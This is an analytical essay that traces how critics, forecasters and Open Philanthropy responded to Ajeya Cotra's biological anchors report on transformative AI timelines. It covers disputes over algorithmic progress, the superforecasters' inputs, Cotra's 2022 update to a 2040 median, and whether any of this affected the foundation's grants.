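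One commenter on the essay defended Cotra, arguing that test-time compute had given developers about two years of progress nearly for free, but that this was a one-time gain because the cost of running a model rises quickly as it works for longer. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets a reward for success, had also produced large gains. The commenter thought this was partly because developers had started from almost nothing, and that the method was still 1,000 to a million times less efficient than ordinary training on text.

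GPT-5 is a problem for predicting AI's abilities from raw training computation alone, but less of a problem for predicting them from effective compute, which also includes gains from better algorithms. If a new technique lets developers reach the same performance with a tenth of the training computation, it counts as a tenfold gain from algorithms. That definition protects Cotra's framework, but it also makes Yudkowsky's prediction hard to test, because almost any new method would count as faster algorithmic progress.

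The two sides would need to agree in advance on what counts as a change of paradigm. One possible test is a sudden break in the trend, after which more computation no longer predicts better performance. By late 2026 there was little sign of such a break. Google DeepMind's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt, and the company credited an above-trend result for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computation and organizational investment. By that test, Alexander's judgment still held. Yudkowsky's weaker claim, that methods would improve faster than Cotra allowed, had also held up.

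### Whether the answer came first

A reader of Alexander's retrospective proposed another explanation for the error. Social pressure might have more or less settled the date in advance, so that if Cotra had used the right figure for algorithms, she would have adjusted something else to keep the result reasonable. The reader was suggesting ordinary motivated reasoning, not deception. As evidence, the reader noted that she later shortened her timeline in the same direction as opinion around her, and that she attributed the change mostly to thinking and talking with people. The reader also noted that she made this change before ChatGPT caused the biggest shift in opinion, which weakens the case.

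Alexander replied that looking into the details had made him believe this less. Cotra had only one suitable study of algorithmic progress, so she had little freedom to choose a different number. She openly used a slower rate than the study's, but even a rate faster than the study's by a similar amount would have given a date much too late.

The reader replied that Cotra had latitude in choosing the other inputs. Her 2022 update listed about five changes that shortened her timeline, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. So in 2020, a reasonable version of the same model could have given an earlier date.

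Cotra also had more room to choose a faster rate of algorithmic progress than Alexander acknowledged. In the slower of Hernandez and Brown's two translation results, the compute needed for the same performance halves every six months, a 4x gain each year. With her other growth rates and no cap, that rate closes the gap of seven orders of magnitude in eight years instead of 18. She could defend preferring the image data, which covered a longer period and more models. But the faster figure was in the same paper and came from language, which GPT-3 had just made the most important area of AI.

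There is some evidence against the explanation that institutional pressure at Open Philanthropy fixed the date. A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* agreed that the foundation's view in 2020 amounted to a median about 30 years away, but recalled that Cotra's was its only report to give that figure. If staff had been under strong pressure to reach 2050, the other reports should have reached it too. The reader who proposed the pressure explanation admitted that it was "worryingly difficult to properly falsify". Cotra underestimated both algorithmic progress and the later growth in spending, as would be expected under social pressure, but this does not settle the question because two independent errors have an even chance of being in the same direction.

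### Judging the method by the result

Alexander saw the outcome as encouraging for forecasters, since correcting just two inputs would have made the forecast look prescient. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that averaging several guesses works only if the process that produces them is sound, and that Cotra's process was not.

The essay compares her approach with a Fermi estimate, which is made by multiplying a series of rough guesses. If each of five guesses is wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. The essay's own Fermi estimate of the number of car dealerships in the United States was about ten times too low. The method fails completely if one of the guesses has no connection to reality.

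The essay treats the evolution anchor as a sign that this had happened. More than 90% of the computation the anchor counts took place in nematodes, which the essay describes as seemingly irrelevant to how humans evolved. Alexander had said that such extremes did not matter because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. The essay replies by comparing this to an economist who forecasts growth of 2.5%, with a 10% chance that Christ returns and ends the economy and a 10% chance that aliens arrive and make everyone rich. Those two possibilities also cancel out, but a prime minister would stop trusting the rest of the forecast.

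The nematode comparison is a fair warning about the anchors, but the errors that people have since been able to measure were elsewhere. Cotra underestimated yearly algorithmic progress by a factor of about 2.3. A Fermi estimate can easily absorb an error close to that size, but this one was in a growth rate, so it compounds to a factor of about 20,000 over 12 years. The nematode comparison would not have warned a reader of this error, which was in a trend taken from an ordinary measurement of computer programs.

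The essay ends by arguing that a forecast should be judged by whether it was correct, and that Yudkowsky's was much better than Cotra's. A commenter illustrated this with the story of a retired engineer who shows people where to look to fix a machine, charging $5 for the chalk mark and $495 for knowing where to put it. The commenter compared a 169-page report with graphs to the $5 chalk mark.

Cotra's forecast loses credit if TAI arrives soon. In 2022 Astral Codex Ten gave the model's probability of TAI by 2031 as 10%, so if it arrives by then, someone who had said 50% will have given the outcome five times the probability. But Yudkowsky never gave a probability for any such year. His essay also left out his reasons for expecting an early date, so readers in 2021 could see where he thought Cotra had gone wrong but could not check those reasons.

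Another commenter thought the report had some value as a private exercise, but that publishing an estimate with so many caveats was a mistake. In 2015 this person had to forecast the market for carbon fiber in cars ten years ahead and found that reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. The commenter's report explained this and, instead of a number, offered a flowchart of possible developments with advice on how to respond to each. Open Philanthropy would have found that less useful, because it wanted a probability for 2036. Cotra's answer, 15% to 18%, was too low by current standards, but it was high enough for the foundation to keep acting on its earlier guess of at least 10%.

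## Use by academics and professional forecasters

Cotra appears never to have submitted the report to a journal or posted it on arXiv, where AI researchers usually share papers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organization RAND, still cites it by linking to her LessWrong announcement. The review calls the report the most influential of the models that forecast AI from computing power.

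Epoch AI wrote in 2022 that, anecdotally, the report's results had already informed work on AI governance, although probably few people had read the whole report.

### How other writers cite it

Some papers simply quote the date. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes the report in a survey of timeline forecasts. It briefly describes the anchors and trends, then gives a median of 2052 and a 15% chance of TAI by 2036 without discussing them further. The two figures are slightly mismatched, since 2052 comes from the model and 15% from Cotra's 2022 update.

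Davidson's extension of the model, by contrast, uses Cotra's training requirements as an input. The same survey notes this and lists his median of 2043 after hers. Readers could easily count the two dates as separate evidence, although they share the input that critics disputed most.

Sarma and colleagues credit models like Cotra's with using measurable quantities and requiring forecasters to state their assumptions. Their main objection, similar to Yudkowsky's, is that the step from brain-equivalent computation to human-level AI is "assumed rather than demonstrated".

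They also write that modest changes in the biological estimates can shift the forecast by decades. This is too strong, at least for changes that make the date earlier. When Hobbhahn cut the computation of a transformative model thirtyfold relative to the brain's, the medium-horizon date moved eight years earlier. They distinguish human-level AI from transformative AI, but then describe Cotra's median as a date for human-level AI. Language models wrote most of the review's text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

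Their most important finding is that nobody has systematically replicated the report's model or tried to break it. They cite Lin and Yudkowsky as thoughtful critics, but contrast the model with climate models, which large communities of experts have tested for decades. They recommend independent replication, rival models with different structures, and teams whose job is to find ways the forecast could fail.

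Outsiders had already checked parts of the report's code and assumptions. Hobbhahn had rerun the code with new inputs, and nostalgebraist had tested how much the result depended on hardware prices. But these were individual efforts, guided by what interested each person, and neither was a full check.

Most of the detailed discussion took place online. The responses listed in Aldred's *AI timelines by bio anchors* (2022) are almost all forum posts, blog posts and interviews. A later LessWrong review, *Timelines to Transformative AI*, examines two models in detail, including Cotra's.

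A few writers suggest why the report was hard to adopt. Epoch AI points to its length and says it was "still just a draft". Sarma and colleagues call the framework complex and difficult to explain. They also say that computer scientists dominate AI forecasting and that economists and organizational researchers should be more involved. Cotra asked people not to share her graphs widely, which probably also limited the report's use.

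None of them blames the shared folder or the lack of a journal, though both probably mattered. A journal editor would have had to find reviewers, and Cotra would have had to settle on a final version. Anyone who wanted to dispute a number had to cite an unfinished draft. The format hindered examining the report more than citing it. Sarma and colleagues also cite blog posts, newsletters and a post on X.

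### Epoch AI's comparison with other models

In January 2023, Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla compared the biological anchors report with four other models in *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines*. They asked eight members of Epoch AI's staff how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, then scaled each person's answers to add up to one.

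| Model | What it relies on | TAI by 2050 | Median | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bio Anchors" | Computation needed and affordable | 47% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | How long people have tried to build AI without success | 11% | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | How much the economy grew between earlier changes in how it worked | 8% | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights-based model | The rate of major discoveries in AI | 8% | After 3000 | 0.03 |
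| Whole brain emulation | Progress toward simulating a scanned brain | 25% | 2064 | 0.03 |

Epoch AI's staff disagreed about Cotra's model, giving it weights from 0.14 to 0.83. Five of the eight ranked it first, one ranked it level with Davidson's semi-informative priors, and two preferred Davidson's. Epoch AI attributed the disagreement mainly to whether a person trusted models built from detailed trends or models based on broad historical patterns.

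Each person's weights had to add up to one, which excluded the possibility that all five models were wrong. A weight of 0.50 therefore does not mean that the staff gave the model an even chance of being right. Someone who gave Cotra's model a 5% chance and the other four a combined 5% would also assign it a weight of 0.50.

Epoch AI combined the models by multiplying each one's probability by its weight and adding the results. It justified this by treating the models as rival sets of assumptions, as forum readers had done when defending Cotra's averaging against Roodman. For 2050, Cotra's model contributes 0.50 × 47%, or 23.5 percentage points, and the other four together contribute about five. The published total is slightly lower, at 27%, because Epoch AI first fitted a smooth curve to each forecast. Cotra's model, the staff's favorite, has half the weight and a median near 2050, but the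 combined median is 2089 because most of the other models put TAI centuries away or give it little chance at all.

Epoch AI combined forecasts based on personal judgment separately and got a median of 2045. It combined their odds instead of their probabilities because each forecaster had presumably already considered the available models. Cotra's updated forecast had 17% of the weight and Karnofsky's had 12%. Both had drawn on the report, so this median was not an independent check on the model-based result.

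Three months after the review, Epoch AI published its own model, the Direct Approach. Like Cotra's model, it forecasts AI from computing power, but Sarma and colleagues note that it does not rely on biology.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Another group supplied new inputs for Cotra's model. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. They were superforecasters and specialists in AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-stage process in which participants exchanged arguments in teams and each team wrote up the reasons for its forecasts.

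The organizers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *International Journal of Forecasting*) reports that neither side changed the other's views much, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

Three of the tournament's questions roughly matched inputs to Cotra's model. They were about the price of computation, the cost of the largest AI experiment, and how much more efficient training on ImageNet would become. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters and five or six AI specialists answered each one. The tournament had no question about how much computation TAI would take.

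Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, therefore kept Cotra's estimate of the requirement and replaced the trends with the superforecasters' median answers:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
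| Algorithms halve the requirement every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The superforecasters differed most from Cotra on spending. If spending grew at their rate, the most expensive training run of 2050 would cost about $300 million, less than a third of what Cotra expected for 2025. At the prices they forecast, that would buy about 2e28 FLOP. Cotra's trends reach that amount in about 2031, and roughly 10,000 times as much by 2050.

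Hadshar also made an aggressive version, with high estimates for spending and algorithms and a low one for prices, and a conservative version with the opposite estimates.

| Inputs | Affordable by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median for TAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
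| Superforecasters, conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

She treated the range between the aggressive and conservative versions as a 90% interval. The range is probably wider than a 90% interval, because each version sets all three inputs to their extremes at once, and independent errors would rarely all be that large in the same direction.

The questions did not match Cotra's inputs exactly. For example, superforecasters predicted the retail price of a processor, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. Their forecast of faster algorithmic progress covered only image recognition. As a check, Hadshar slowed that rate by a factor of 1.7, her estimate of Cotra's own adjustment, and the results hardly changed. Cotra's caps on total algorithmic progress may partly explain this.

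The superforecasters were far more skeptical about TAI than their inputs to Cotra's model imply. With those inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of TAI by 2070, but their median forecast in a survey at the end of the tournament was 3.75%, roughly a tenth of that. The survey's definition of TAI was also easier to meet, requiring a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, rather than the growth of about 32% a year that Cotra's definition requires. The superforecasters must therefore have rejected much more than her trends.

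But their answers were not entirely consistent. About 26% gave human-level AI at least an even chance by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. They also put the chance of 15% growth by 2100 at 3%, which is lower than the chance they gave for 2070.

### Whose inputs were better

In *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, Hadshar expected Cotra to be closer to the truth on spending and hardware prices, and the superforecasters to be closer on algorithms. She warned that she worked with the institute that had run the tournament, though she disagreed with its forecasters on most of the inputs. Her best guesses included a $650 million training run in 2025 and gave about a 53% chance that the computation for TAI would be affordable by 2050, slightly higher than Cotra's estimate.

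Hadshar assessed Cotra's hardware price forecasts partly using Cotra's 2022 revision, 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar in 2025. Epoch AI's estimate at the time of Hadshar's post was 4.2e18. The original report had assumed 4e17, which was further from Epoch AI's estimate than the superforecasters' 7e17.

Kokotajlo, who had reviewed Hadshar's analysis, objected that it left out the computation required, which he thought mattered far more than the trends. Hadshar replied that the trends matter a great deal to anyone who accepts Cotra's distribution, since using the superforecasters' numbers shifts that person's median by 40 years. Another commenter thought the superforecasters' numbers would make Kokotajlo's date later too, because they include almost no growth in spending.

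A rough calculation supports the commenter, but the delay is much shorter than 40 years. Kokotajlo's median of 2030 implies a requirement of 1e29 FLOP. On the superforecasters' inputs, that much compute becomes affordable in about 2034 if algorithms keep improving at the rate they forecast, or in about 2039 if improvement stops at a hundredfold, the lowest of Cotra's caps. The faster algorithmic progress they forecast offsets much of the effect of their lower spending forecast.

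### What companies went on to spend

The superforecasters' spending forecast for 2024 was already too low at about the time they made it. Hadshar cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train in 2022. GPT-4.5 cost an estimated $400 million, 11 times the superforecasters' figure.

Kokotajlo gave the superforecasters' median for 2030 as $100 million, and GPT-4.5 had also cost four times that much. Their forecasts baffled him because Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it in computing. Relying on Hadshar's average growth rate, he at first thought that even the most aggressive forecasts implied only $140 million by 2032. The aggressive forecast was already $250 million for 2030, still well below the cost of GPT-4.5. A commenter replied that the participants had made their predictions before ChatGPT and before anyone knew much about GPT-4, and that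 the numbers were low but not ridiculous.

Many participants in the tournament applied a modest multiplier to the current cost of training, whereas Cotra had worked backward from what a company could afford if it expected to build a transformative model. Some participants argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that companies were cutting back, or that a shortage of text would keep language models small. Specialists began with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters, then lowered them after discussion, which made them less accurate. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* gives the specialists' median for 2024 as $60 million.

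After technology stocks fell in 2022, Cotra thought her forecast of a $1 billion training run by 2025 was somewhat less likely to come true. Sarma and colleagues put the cost of the largest training runs at $100 million to $1 billion in early 2026, so her figure was at the top of that range and the superforecasters' figure was below it.

Company budgets have since grown much larger. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in that year's third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These figures cover the whole company, not a single training run. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, the largest models of 2030 will require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment if current trends continue.

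The median of about 2090 therefore has little support left, because slow growth in spending was the main reason it came out so late. The superforecasters' direct forecast of TAI is harder to judge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions resolved by 2025. On four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, while specialists had given them 24.6%. The superforecasters had put only a 2.3% chance on AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

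Across all the resolved questions, however, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and neither group's typical member beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views of long-term risk. The superforecasters were clearly wrong about the cost of training and the pace of AI progress, but those errors alone don't establish how far their 3.75% estimate was from the right probability.

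## Which criticisms changed how the report was used

In a post in August 2022, two months before the forecasting tournament ended, Cotra moved her median for TAI from about 2050 to about 2040, away from the superforecasters' view. The post is the best record of which critics influenced her, because she explained each of her reasons and thanked people who helped her reach them. Several others had already argued for earlier dates, but that doesn't show that they changed her mind.

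### Cotra's reasons for an earlier date

Cotra now gave TAI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from 15%) and 60% by 2050 (up from about 50%). Cotra measured the change by comparing odds. For 2036 the calculation is:

(0.35 / 0.65) / (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 3

So what she had seen and worked out since 2020 was about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. For 2050 the ratio is only 1.5, so most of the change was in the near term.

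She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance. The first was that AI might not have to do as much as she had assumed to be transformative. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought systems that automated most of the work of AI research would be enough, since they would soon help build ones that could automate the rest. If people alone would need ten years to develop an AI scientist, AI systems that made the field ten times faster would reduce that to one year.

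A model that only has to do AI research can also be smaller. Under Cotra's formula, training a model a tenth of the size takes about one-sixtieth of the computation, which moves the forecast date nearly five years earlier if her projected trends hold.

The second reason concerned horizon length. Cotra had leaned toward long horizons because she expected that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. She had since seen little evidence that developers could train this ability with less compute than she had thought. But a model that speeds up AI research might not need it. Developers have enormous amounts of code to train on, and much of a programmer's reasoning is visible in the code, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting behind it.

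Third, she gave significant weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly brain size would be enough. Her short-horizon anchor had assumed an average of about 32 subjective seconds per data point, while a language model needs about one. Using one second instead moves that anchor's forecast about four years earlier.

The fourth reason was that growing investment, and AI itself, could speed up research. The other three had smaller effects:

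- Deep learning had kept improving with scale. Cotra's model had given an 80% chance that scaling up 2020 methods would work with a large but not astronomical amount of computation, and two years without a major failure made her modestly more confident.
- AI had improved faster on some benchmarks than forecasters had predicted.
- She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten. Correcting this moves the date a little under three years earlier.

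### Which critics she credited

Cotra thanked Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano for discussing the first reason with her, and Shulman and Daniel Kokotajlo for discussing the second. She credited Shulman with raising the fourth and Tom Davidson with developing it. Kokotajlo was the only one of them who had no ties to Open Philanthropy and the only one who had written a critical review of the report.

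Cotra had also anticipated some of these points. In the 2020 report, she acknowledged that people can break long tasks into short ones, and in her list of open questions she suggested modeling how research spending affects progress. Rohin Shah had given short horizons more weight in October 2020, but she did not name him among the people who changed her mind about them.

Cotra said that her changes came mostly from thinking more and talking with people, and less from events in the world. On her list, only the continued success of scaling and the benchmark results concerned events since 2020.

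She wrote that she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and very rarely that they were too short, although she thought most economists and machine learning researchers would say they were too short. She admitted that she should have been more curious about their objections. She also saw a bias against shortening her timelines, since a large change would make people doubt her earlier judgment. The people she talked to influenced her, but their agreement with each other is weak evidence that they were right.

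Some arguments for early dates did not persuade Cotra. Kokotajlo had wanted to use the framework to predict a "point of no return" instead of TAI. Cotra was unsure what the phrase meant and expected changing course to become gradually harder, with some opportunities remaining until very late. She also did not expect somebody to stumble on a "deep core of intelligence" that would suddenly make AI much more general. One reader asked whether the ability to automate AI research was such a core. Cotra replied that coding models would take over more and more of a researcher's work, perhaps quickly, without a moment when everything "snaps into place".

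Cotra's biggest omission was the rate of algorithmic progress, which Astral Codex Ten later blamed for most of her error. A reader asked whether she still expected algorithmic efficiency to double every two and a half years, given that Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI had reportedly suggested it was now doubling every year. Cotra expected faster research to speed up the trend, but she kept her original starting rate.

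### Reasons for later dates

One of Cotra's reasons for a later date came from DeepMind's 2022 work on a language model called Chinchilla. She had assumed that the training data a model needs grows as its number of parameters to the power 0.8, but DeepMind found that it should grow in direct proportion. If the two rules agree for a model the size of GPT-3, a brain-sized model, which has about 1,700 times as many parameters, would need about four times as much data as Cotra had assumed. On her trends, that would delay TAI by a little under two years.

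Some readers found the later date puzzling, because the discovery had shown developers how to get better results from the same computation. Whether the discovery moves a forecast earlier or later depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. Reaching a given level of performance now takes less computation, which suggests an earlier date. But Cotra held the size of the model fixed, using the brain as her guide, and a model of that size now seemed to need more data. One reader thought moving the date later made sense only for someone who relied mainly on biology, and considered that reliance a mistake.

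Eight months after Yudkowsky urged people to abandon brain-based estimates, Cotra was still using one to interpret a new result. Her forecast date had moved in the direction he wanted, but for reasons other than his.

Another reader thought regulation could delay powerful AI for a long time. Chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide, so governments could restrict them, as they already restrict nuclear power and human cloning. Others replied that people would react too late and that governments would want powerful AI for themselves. Cotra's 2020 report had left out events that might halt normal progress. The reader who raised regulation accepted this as long as forecasters stated the exclusion, but said a 20-year delay would make such a forecast look bad whatever its other merits.

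A critic also objected to the shape of her new forecast, which gave TAI almost a 4% chance in each year from 2036 to 2040, then only 1% a year until 2050. Cotra explained that spending on training was growing quickly because it had started low, and that this growth could not continue indefinitely, so progress would slow if the boom did not produce TAI. The critic agreed but thought nobody could be sure the slowdown would come right around 2040. Allowing for that uncertainty would spread the probability more evenly.

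Most people who heard about the update probably heard only the new median. Stein-Perlman (2022) shared the update on the EA Forum under the title *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. A reader suggested adding the 15% chance of TAI by 2030 to the title, so that nobody would think they were safe until 2040.

### Davidson's model of AI research

Davidson's 2023 model addressed Cotra's fourth reason. In 2020 she had extrapolated past trends in algorithms and computer prices without modeling their causes. Davidson estimated how much research each improvement takes, then forecast how much research people and AI would do. Suppose human researchers halve the computation needed for TAI every three years. If AI triples useful research and nothing else limits progress, the next halving takes one year, and better AI then does still more research.

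People already disagreed about whether anything else limits progress. A reader of Cotra's update argued that AI research depends heavily on computation for experiments. The reader said that the fastest recent gains had come from applying fairly simple methods with a lot of computation, and that automating the researchers would not make the computers faster. In Cotra's example, if researchers spend half of a ten-year period waiting for experiments, making the researchers ten times faster cuts the total to five and a half years rather than one.

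Davidson's work influenced Cotra before he published it. Scott Alexander wrote that she moved her estimate to 2040 partly because she had read Davidson's model and partly for other reasons. The passage is reproduced in *Ajeya Cotra*, a page on a wiki about Alexander's blog. The dates are consistent with this, because Davidson had a basic version of the model in a spreadsheet by December 2021.

They also counter the suspicion that Open Philanthropy waited until ChatGPT had made short timelines respectable. The foundation published the model two months after ChatGPT's release, but an engineer who had worked on the model recalled in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that a nearly final report had been ready well before then. Shah added that a large, slow-moving organization was unlikely to have noticed the change in opinion, revised its strategy and prepared a polished report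 in two months.

This is the best-documented case of a criticism changing the model. The change moved the median forecast ten years earlier, and later forecasters put their measurements into Davidson's version instead of Cotra's.

### The AI Worldviews Contest

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy invited people to challenge its views on when advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. It received 135 entries and awarded six essays a total of $225,000, with two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. It gave the Forecasting Research Institute another $75,000 for a report on the 2022 tournament. Open Philanthropy called that report the best recent challenge to its view of AI.

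Yudkowsky said in 2025 that all the money had gone to critiques "arguing for longer timelines and lower risk". He was essentially right about the direction of the critiques. A foundation staff member acknowledged in the comments that the winning essays were more skeptical of AI risk than the foundation was. The tournament's superforecasters had also put TAI much later than Cotra did. But according to one reader, five of the six winning essays were about risk, so most of the essay prize money had little to do with timelines.

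The exception was an essay about interest rates. It argued that if investors expected AI to soon make everyone much richer or kill everyone, they would have less reason to save, and interest rates would be higher. Several readers replied that investors obviously did not expect this, and that the essay gave little reason to think the investors were right. Another doubted that rates would rise, because eager investors might put more money into the market and push rates down. Neither the essay's argument nor these replies depended on how much computation TAI would take.

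The staff member said it was unsurprising that the best challenges were more skeptical than the foundation. That is only a partial explanation, because the judges' own probabilities of human-level AI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, so a good argument for 80% would also have challenged them. Marius Hobbhahn entered such an argument, *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, but did not win. He addressed Cotra's model directly and maintained that his objections still applied after her 2022 update.

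If strong entries had been equally likely to take either side, the chance of all six winners being on the skeptical side would have been only 1 in 64. But the announcement does not break down the 135 entries by position, and skeptics may have written more of the good ones. The judges also said that another panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. The result is consistent with, but does not prove, Yudkowsky's charge that the foundation was comfortable only with criticism from one side.

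He also suggested that the superforecasters might have sensed which kind of disagreement the foundation wanted. This is less likely because Open Philanthropy had not paid specifically for the tournament. It recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research in December 2022, two months after the tournament ended. Another participant in the 2025 discussion pointed out that forecasters trying to please the foundation would have predicted much more spending on AI than they did.

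One reader asked whether any essay had mattered in the ways the contest's rules described, such as by changing a judge's probability or clarifying a point central to the debate. The staff member had already said that Open Philanthropy had no single view and that the essays had not moved the judges' opinions very far overall. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, thought most of the effort would go to waste because the foundation hadn't said which arguments the judges found useful and which they rejected. Another reader was upset because the choice of winners seemed to suggest that the foundation now considered the problem less urgent.

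### Whether the median guided the foundation's grants

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in December 2025 and asked people to contradict his account of Open Philanthropy. He believed it had based its funding on poor forecasts and promoted them over better ones. He recalled staff telling him in person that Cotra's report, together with Joe Carlsmith's on AI risk, represented the foundation's view and would affect whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute got money. He asked for evidence that people who expected AI sooner, or thought it more dangerous, had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

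Shah accepted Yudkowsky's summary of the foundation's timeline but doubted that the timeline had much effect on grants for technical research, because people usually prefer to plan for early dates, when they have a better chance of making a difference. He also did not think the foundation had pressed its views on researchers. While he was at a research center it funded, he asked a foundation staff member for an opinion on a question, and the staff member declined to give one so that grantees would not simply adopt it.

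Karnofsky had overseen the foundation's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022. He wrote that he had spent a lot of time on what the foundation should do if only ten, five or three years remained. In *Where AI forecasting stands today*, from 2021, he had based his own probabilities on several technical reports, including Cotra's. The philosopher William MacAskill recalled in the EA Forum copy of the discussion that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast.

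These people were defending their own decisions, or those of colleagues and funders. Cotra's 2022 post is better evidence because she wrote it before the dispute. She thought her earlier date should in theory move money to AI risk from areas such as preventing pandemics, but that in practice it would not, because the foundation had already wanted to spend more on AI and lacked the capacity to find and assess enough grants. She expected the main change in her own behavior to be expressing more urgency when recruiting people. So a ten-year change in the median does not seem to have changed the budget much.

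Yudkowsky still thought that a foundation that funded research "just in case", while doubting that the danger was near or severe, would attract work that did more harm than good. The accounts of how staff planned do not settle this, because staff could plan for AI arriving early and still fund the wrong projects.

Some participants also disagreed about what publishing the report had meant. Owen Cotton-Barratt saw it as an honest attempt to work out the answer in public, and thought it useful that anyone had started a discussion at that level of detail. Yudkowsky accepted that its authors were earnest but did not think that excused them. He would not have objected if the foundation had labeled the report obviously wrong but possibly worth building on.

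### Whether Yudkowsky's essay had any effect

Yudkowsky wrote that his 2021 critique had "roughly zero impact or effect" on Open Philanthropy, as he had expected. Cotra responded seriously in the comments, as did Karnofsky in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. But neither accepted his main argument, and none of the reasons Cotra gave for her update depended on it. His description is accurate if "effect" means a change in the foundation's method.

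Private influence is harder to rule out. One commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018 at which people close to the foundation took short timelines seriously but did not want this known, because they feared it would attract people to AI who would not take the risks seriously. If such conversations were common, public posts are an incomplete record of who persuaded whom. But this applies to every critic, so it is no reason to credit Yudkowsky in particular.

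Karnofsky, who now thought TAI more likely than not by about 2031, wrote that one critic, Kokotajlo, had been "more correct" in an earlier exchange with him. He could think of very few people who had publicly given equally specific forecasts that now looked better than his own. He was judging in hindsight, and did not say that Kokotajlo had persuaded him at the time or that better forecasts would have led to better grants. He thought that many people with the shortest timelines had wanted the foundation to do less on policy and spend money faster, and that following their advice would often have made things worse.

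Shah thought the main thing missing from Cotra's model was AI's effect on AI research, but noted that Open Philanthropy had pointed this out itself through Davidson's work. This is a reasonable defense of the foundation's willingness to correct the model.

Others argued that nobody had yet shown the original date to be wrong. The commenter titotal pointed out that human-level AI had not arrived, so nobody could know whether a forecast of its date was bad. Matthew Barnett defended the 2050 median by pointing to how much economic growth Cotra's definition requires, when most economists consider even 6% a year implausible this century. Her 2022 update weakens this defense somewhat. By then she thought that systems able to do most AI research would soon lead to that kind of growth, so the arrival of such systems in the next few years would be evidence against her 2020 forecast before the growth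 appeared in economic statistics.

### What later forecasters kept

Kokotajlo's later work shows most clearly how other people used the report. The AI Futures Project's original model predicts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Like Cotra, the forecasters estimate how much effective compute this will take, but they base their estimate on METR's measurements of task length rather than on the brain.

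One participant in the December discussion thought Kokotajlo's work had so little in common with Cotra's that it was strange for him to describe it as building on hers. His account deserves more weight, since he was describing where he got the idea. He had largely replaced Cotra's anchors nine months before Yudkowsky's essay appeared, so he did not need it to persuade him to rely less on biology.

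In the table below, a criticism counts as adopted if Cotra or a later user of her framework changed a forecast to reflect it, and as answered if someone defended the report against it. It counts as ignored if Cotra did not respond to it in her 2022 forecast and it had no visible effect on that forecast.

| Criticism | Raised by | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research would be enough for TAI | Shulman, Christiano | Cotra's main reason for moving to 2040 | Adopted |
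| Short horizons deserve more weight | Shah, Kokotajlo, Shulman | Cotra agreed and credited Kokotajlo and Shulman | Adopted |
| AI will speed up AI research before TAI | Shulman, Davidson | Cotra moved her date; Davidson built it into the model | Adopted |
| TAI needs far less computation than the anchors suggest | Kokotajlo | Cotra lowered her estimate, but for narrower reasons | Partly adopted |
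| Algorithms improve faster than Cotra assumed | Hobbhahn, readers of the 2022 update | Cotra kept her starting rate; later users of Davidson's model replaced it | Ignored by Cotra, adopted by others |
| The growth trends need ranges, not single values | Barnett, in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*; Hobbhahn | Hobbhahn widened his own forecast by hand | Ignored by Cotra |
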